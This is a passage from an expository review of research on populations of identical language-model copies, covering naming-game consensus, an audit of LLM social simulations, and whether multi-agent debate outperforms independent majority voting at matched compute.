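The classical naming game with a fixed preference only amplifies that preference. Initial preferences also did not predict the differences between models. Copies of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi-4 populations favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

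Copies with the same weights can still fail to agree. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on either word when choosing between "less" and "more". The mathematical analysis shows that consensus on either word is unstable, so a population close to agreement tends to move away from it.

### Why large populations become predictable

When GPT-4o populations chose between "White" and "African", the share of agreeing runs that settled on "African" rose with population size, from 59.9% with three copies to 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000.

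The reason is that chance matters less in large populations. In a group of three, one or two unlikely early choices can decide the outcome. In a group of 1,000, such choices mostly cancel out, while the shared tilt pushes every copy towards the same word. If each copy independently picks a particular word with probability 0.55 and the group adopts the majority's choice, that word wins 57% of the time with three copies, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001. The many random meetings in the naming game average out chance in a similar way, although the copies do not vote.

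The outcome became certain at a population size of two copies for Llama with "short" and "tall", and at about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

In small populations, copies agree within a run but different runs settle on different words, which suggests that the copies influence each other. In large populations, every run ends with the same word. Isolated copies with a strong preference for that word would produce the same result, so an observer who sees only the final choices can't tell whether the copies interacted.

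Reversals remain informative, because copies that simply kept their initial preference would settle on the other word. A reversal might still come from how copies respond to experience regardless of their partner, but that makes it harder to explain why reversal depends on population size. Llama populations reversed the preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members. The prompts did not mention population size, so it could affect a copy only through its partners' choices. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) applies the same idea to networks by reusing the stored policies while changing which copies can meet, so the weights' contribution stays fixed.

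Researchers can also start large populations from different histories. In the preprint's analysis of GPT-4o, consensus on "White" and consensus on "African" were both stable. A large population that starts with empty memories should always reach "African", but one that already agrees on "White" should stay there. Both populations have the same weights, so the weights alone cannot explain the difference.

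De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, observed this kind of dependence in a different experiment, with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. In each step, one copy saw the opinions of all the others and chose between the two. If m is the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability of choosing the first was approximately

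P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where β measures how strongly copies follow the majority and h is their shared bias. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, for example, a copy chooses the first opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group holds the second. A group that starts with such a majority therefore keeps the second opinion, even though every copy slightly favours the first.

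Populations of 50 Gemma 3 copies chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They consistently moved to the first from an even split, but when 90% started with the second, almost every run ended with the second. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", they moved to renewable energy from every starting point, as expected if the copies shared a strong preference. The copies had no memory of earlier steps, so the starting majority could persist only through the opinions they saw. The design resembles Yang's comparison of initial and final opinions.

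### An audit of published simulations

The problem of models recognizing experiments extends well beyond the naming game. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) proposes six requirements for simulations that claim to show how people behave in groups, and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The percentages in the table exclude studies that did not report enough information.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
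|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another's actions, not to statistics supplied by researchers | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update lasting internal states | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions do not push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
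| Realism | Researchers compare results with data about real people | 36.1% |

The audit found that 91.1% of studies failed at least one requirement, and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. Six recent models correctly identified an experiment's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot review. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the increase to more capable models, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the difference in samples may also have contributed.

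The models also judged that 50.6% of instructions steered agents too much. This figure is uncertain because the models disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra approved 28% of the instructions and Gemini 3.7 Flash approved 73%.

A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while taking part, and the same limitation applies to the questions Barrie and Törnberg asked. Repeating experiments with different instructions is a better test. In a simulation of fake news, researchers had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits existing views. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the news from 56% to 33%.

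Another experiment tested the theory that friendships and enmities settle into balanced patterns, such as three people who are all friends. The share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation and the prompts no longer revealed the theory. Conversation alone made almost no difference, but hiding the theory reduced the share by 26 points, which suggests that recognizing the theory had affected the agents' choices. In a third experiment, on the growth of friendship networks, the main pattern remained after the changes.

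The audit targets studies that use models as substitutes for people, which Ashery and colleagues say they did not do. Identical agents are a flaw in a simulation of human society, but they are the subject of a study of how copies behave together. A study could also meet all six principles and still mistake similarity due to shared weights for influence. Giving each copy a different persona can satisfy the Profile requirement, but the copies still have the same weights, and none of the principles requires an isolated baseline.

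## Whether debate adds anything to independent votes

Copies in a multi-agent debate need to agree on the right answer, whereas copies in a naming game succeed if they agree on any word. Each debating copy first answers a question alone. In later rounds it reads the other copies' latest answers, usually with their reasoning, and may revise its own. The group's answer is the one that most copies give in the last round.

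If a group of debating copies does better than a single copy, the messages they exchanged may not have helped. The group also produced several answers and took a vote, which it could have done without communicating. To measure what communication adds, researchers need to compare the debate with a vote among the same number of isolated copies.

### What voting does for identical copies

Suppose five copies answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p. The majority is right with probability

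10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

A majority vote of five copies is right 68% of the time on questions that each copy has a 60% chance of answering correctly, but only 32% of the time on questions where that chance is 40%. On an even mix of such questions, both a single copy and the vote are right half the time. All five copies are weak on the same questions, so the vote's losses on those cancel its gains on the others.

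Shared weaknesses can cancel the benefit of voting even when copies are usually right. If each copy is right 90% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is 62%, and a majority vote of five copies also scores 62%. Five copies that were each right 62% of the time on every question would score 72%.

Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered. If a copy gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the most common answer among five copies is right 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. With enough copies, a vote almost always returns the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

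### The case that voting does the work

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a model. The vote used the answers the copies gave before any debate. The table shows average accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
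| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate seem to add 1.7 points for Qwen and 7.3 for Llama over a single copy, but debate scores about 3 points lower than the vote for each model. For Qwen, the whole deficit comes from an arithmetic test on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. The two methods tied at about 73% on the other six benchmarks. For Llama, the vote still led by 2.5 points without the arithmetic test. These results are better evidence that debate added nothing than that it did harm.

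Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of belief. Each copy holds some points for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, the copy adds one point to an answer for every copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose that each of five copies starts with three points for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three copies answer correctly. Adding one point per answer then brings the points to six and four, which leaves the chance of a correct answer at 60%. If four copies are right, the chance rises to 70%, and if only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible rounds, it stays at 60%. This makes the chance a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

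The theorem concerns the expected accuracy of each copy, which can stay the same while the final vote gets worse. In the example, the vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate and 66.7% after one round. Chance in the first round moves all the copies in the same direction, so the vote corrects their individual errors less well.

The theorem assumes that a copy's belief equals the average belief of the copies it reads, which holds for identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that every answer counts equally, however good the argument for it. A copy that can recognise a valid proof would violate this second assumption, so experiments have to show whether real copies only count answers. In the benchmark tests, the copies' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

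Choi and colleagues also tried to bias the debate towards correct answers. When a Qwen copy that gave the correct answer had to keep it, accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. This rule requires knowing the correct answer, and some of the gain would occur without debate. For example, a copy that is right half the time succeeds 87.5% of the time if it gets three independent attempts and is stopped at a correct one. Practical versions that favoured the majority's answer reached at most 76.3%, slightly less than the plain vote.

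### Theories and designs in which debate helps

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion using a different theoretical model. In their model, a copy's answer depends on how it interprets the question. When it reads another answer, it gives more weight to the interpretations that were more likely to produce that answer. They prove that debate beats the initial vote under certain conditions, including that at least one first answer points to the correct interpretation more strongly than to any other, and that answers are independent once the interpretation is fixed.

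Several wrong answers can outweigh a correct first answer. Suppose one answer favours the correct interpretation by 3 to 1, and four others favour the same wrong one by 2 to 1 each. Together, the five answers multiply the odds of the correct interpretation by 3/16. If the four wrong answers reflect one bias in the shared weights, treating them as independent evidence makes the error worse. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses a similar theory and warns that correlated answers can entrench shared misconceptions.

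Hu and colleagues found mixed results. On LLMBar, which tests how well a model judges other models' responses, debate scored 1.0 to 4.1 points higher than the vote for all four models. On a set of reasoning problems, debate scored less than a point higher for two models and 4.4 and 7.8 points lower for the other two.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten first answers and started the debate with five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. They also trained the copies to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take the others' confidence into account. If confident answers are more often correct, using confidence in this way can break the martingale. Suppose that each correct answer adds 1.5 points and each wrong one adds 1. A copy that starts with 3 points for the correct answer and 2 for wrong ones, and then sees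 three correct and two wrong answers, moves to 7.5 and 4 points. Its chance of being right rises from 60% to 65%.

Averaged over the eight test sets, debate with both changes scored 75.1% for Qwen2.5 7B and 70.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Votes scored 72.6% and 68.1%, and ordinary debate scored 69.1% and 66.5%. But debate with both changes used trained copies, extra first answers and five rounds of text, and the main results include no vote among the trained copies. Such a vote could give more weight to confident answers, which would use the same information about correctness without any messages between copies.

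Another approach is to consult other agents only about difficult questions. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theories describe different situations, because debate neither helps nor hurts among equals but can help when one agent has a useful correction. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults others, one at a time, only if the token probabilities of its answer indicate uncertainty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, the system scored 87.2%, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for ordinary debate. It used about 1,100 tokens per problem, while the vote used 5,200.

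The saving is large, but the lead over the vote is only four problems. The saving may also come from stopping early on easy problems, which doesn't require communication. The natural comparison would be a system that draws extra isolated answers only when the first is uncertain.

### Matching the cost and the final vote

Three copies that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so a vote of three gives the isolated copies only a third as many attempts. The debating copies also spend tokens reading one another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many isolated answers cost as many tokens as a debate. For n copies and T rounds, counting the first, in which each copy reads only the others' latest answers, the number is

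k = nT + (T − 1) × n × (n − 1) × r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one isolated call. With five copies, three rounds and answers as long as the prompt, r is 0.5 and k is 15 + 20 = 35. A vote of five would use only a seventh as many tokens as the debate.

Comparing debate with voting does not always require equal computation. If a vote does as well as a debate with less computation, the debate has no advantage for the computation it uses. But if a debate beats a vote that used less, the extra computation may be responsible, so evidence for debate requires a vote that uses at least as much. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and a result for repeated sampling was also available. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system did not beat repeated sampling. Six of the nine studies were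 already sceptical of multi-agent systems, so these figures may not represent the whole field.

Reading other copies' text also takes up tokens that a copy could use for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves that, for a model with a fixed token budget, voting is at least as accurate as debate unless the other copies' text raises the highest accuracy a copy can reach.

Debate and independent voting should also use the same method to combine answers, because a better method can improve accuracy by itself. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers from a small Qwen model for each of 12,032 exam questions and divided them into 16 groups. Each group kept more of its vote the more its members agreed, and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This scored 42.2%, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote of the groups, even though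 no copy read another's answer. If a debate ends with a judge that breaks ties, as in *When Debate Helps* (2026), the isolated answers should go through the same judge.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting, using the same number of answers for each, in 23 open-weight models, including several released in 2026. On four sets of questions, one copy averaged 80.4%, three copies that debated for three rounds averaged 84.4%, and a vote among nine copies averaged 84.8%. The debates generated about as much text as the votes but used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the debating copies also read one another's answers.

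A technical fault initially made debate look worse. Long transcripts filled the context windows of five models, which then returned empty answers that were scored as wrong. In a comparison across team sizes, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before the correction and by 0.1 after it. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because strong ones leave little room for improvement on such tests, so the result may not hold for larger models on harder problems. Debates among three different models also scored lower than votes by the same models, by 1.0 point, even though different models' errors are often less correlated than those of copies.

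*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate did slightly better than voting on average under equal limits, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Debate may therefore help on particular questions, but a user would need to know in advance which ones.

### Changed answers and better answers

Messages can change many answers without improving the group's decision. Suppose five copies, each independently right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, read one another's answers and all adopt the majority's. About 30% of the answers change, 19% from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong. The copies' average accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but a vote before any messages would have given the same group answer.

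Something similar may have happened in Ferreira and colleagues' debates. Copies changed from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, close to the ratio in the example. Individual copies improved on balance, which the martingale model does not predict, yet the debates did no better than votes.

Researchers can test whether messages changed answers by comparing debate with isolated copies that are asked to reconsider. To test whether debate is worth using, they need to compare it with the best isolated method that uses the same amount of compute, which may be a vote or a longer attempt by one copy. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that debate clearly beat a single direct answer, but that copies correcting their own work in isolation matched or exceeded debate on difficult exam questions for all three models tested.

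Influence can also make a group's errors harder to notice. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 exam questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote of 16 copies scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, although the difference could easily be due to chance. The debating copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five isolated copies, so an operator who trusted unanimous answers would be misled much more often after a debate.

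Newer models sometimes argue a lot without changing their answers much. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested groups of GPT-5.6 models, and mixed groups that also included Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, on 50 opinion questions. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile ones. But members' final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of cases. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment measures changes of position, not accuracy. Some of the changes might have happened without a debate.

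### When copies hold different information

If every copy receives the same input, messages cannot add information about the answer that the input lacks. They can still help a copy work out what the input implies, but so can more isolated reasoning. Debate is more useful when each copy has information the others lack. If that information is synergistic, meaning the answer can be determined only from all the parts together, a copy on its own may do no better than chance, but copies that exchange their parts can find it.

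Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a hidden-profile task. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five copies saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. The copies could identify the right candidate only by combining their evidence.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% |
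| Debate with messages from other cases | 24.8% |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2% |
| Vote of five | 7.7% |
| Vote of 30 | 1.0% |

Voting made the result worse because each copy's partial evidence favored the wrong candidate, and more votes amplified that error. Debate beat the vote of 30 by 17 points with almost the same compute, but it still did worse than guessing (25%) and a debate with irrelevant messages. Its lead over the vote is therefore poor evidence that the copies shared useful information.

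The transcripts suggest why. All five copies mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases, and real messages kept the copies on their shared wrong answer. When all five had chosen the wrong candidate, a copy abandoned that choice 4% of the time after real messages and 63% after irrelevant ones. The debate with irrelevant messages used 48% more tokens, so the two conditions were not perfectly matched.

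A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did no better. In a smaller test with 50 cases, it was always right when one copy had all the evidence but never right when the evidence was split among the copies. 94% of its text was reasoning that the other copies could not read.
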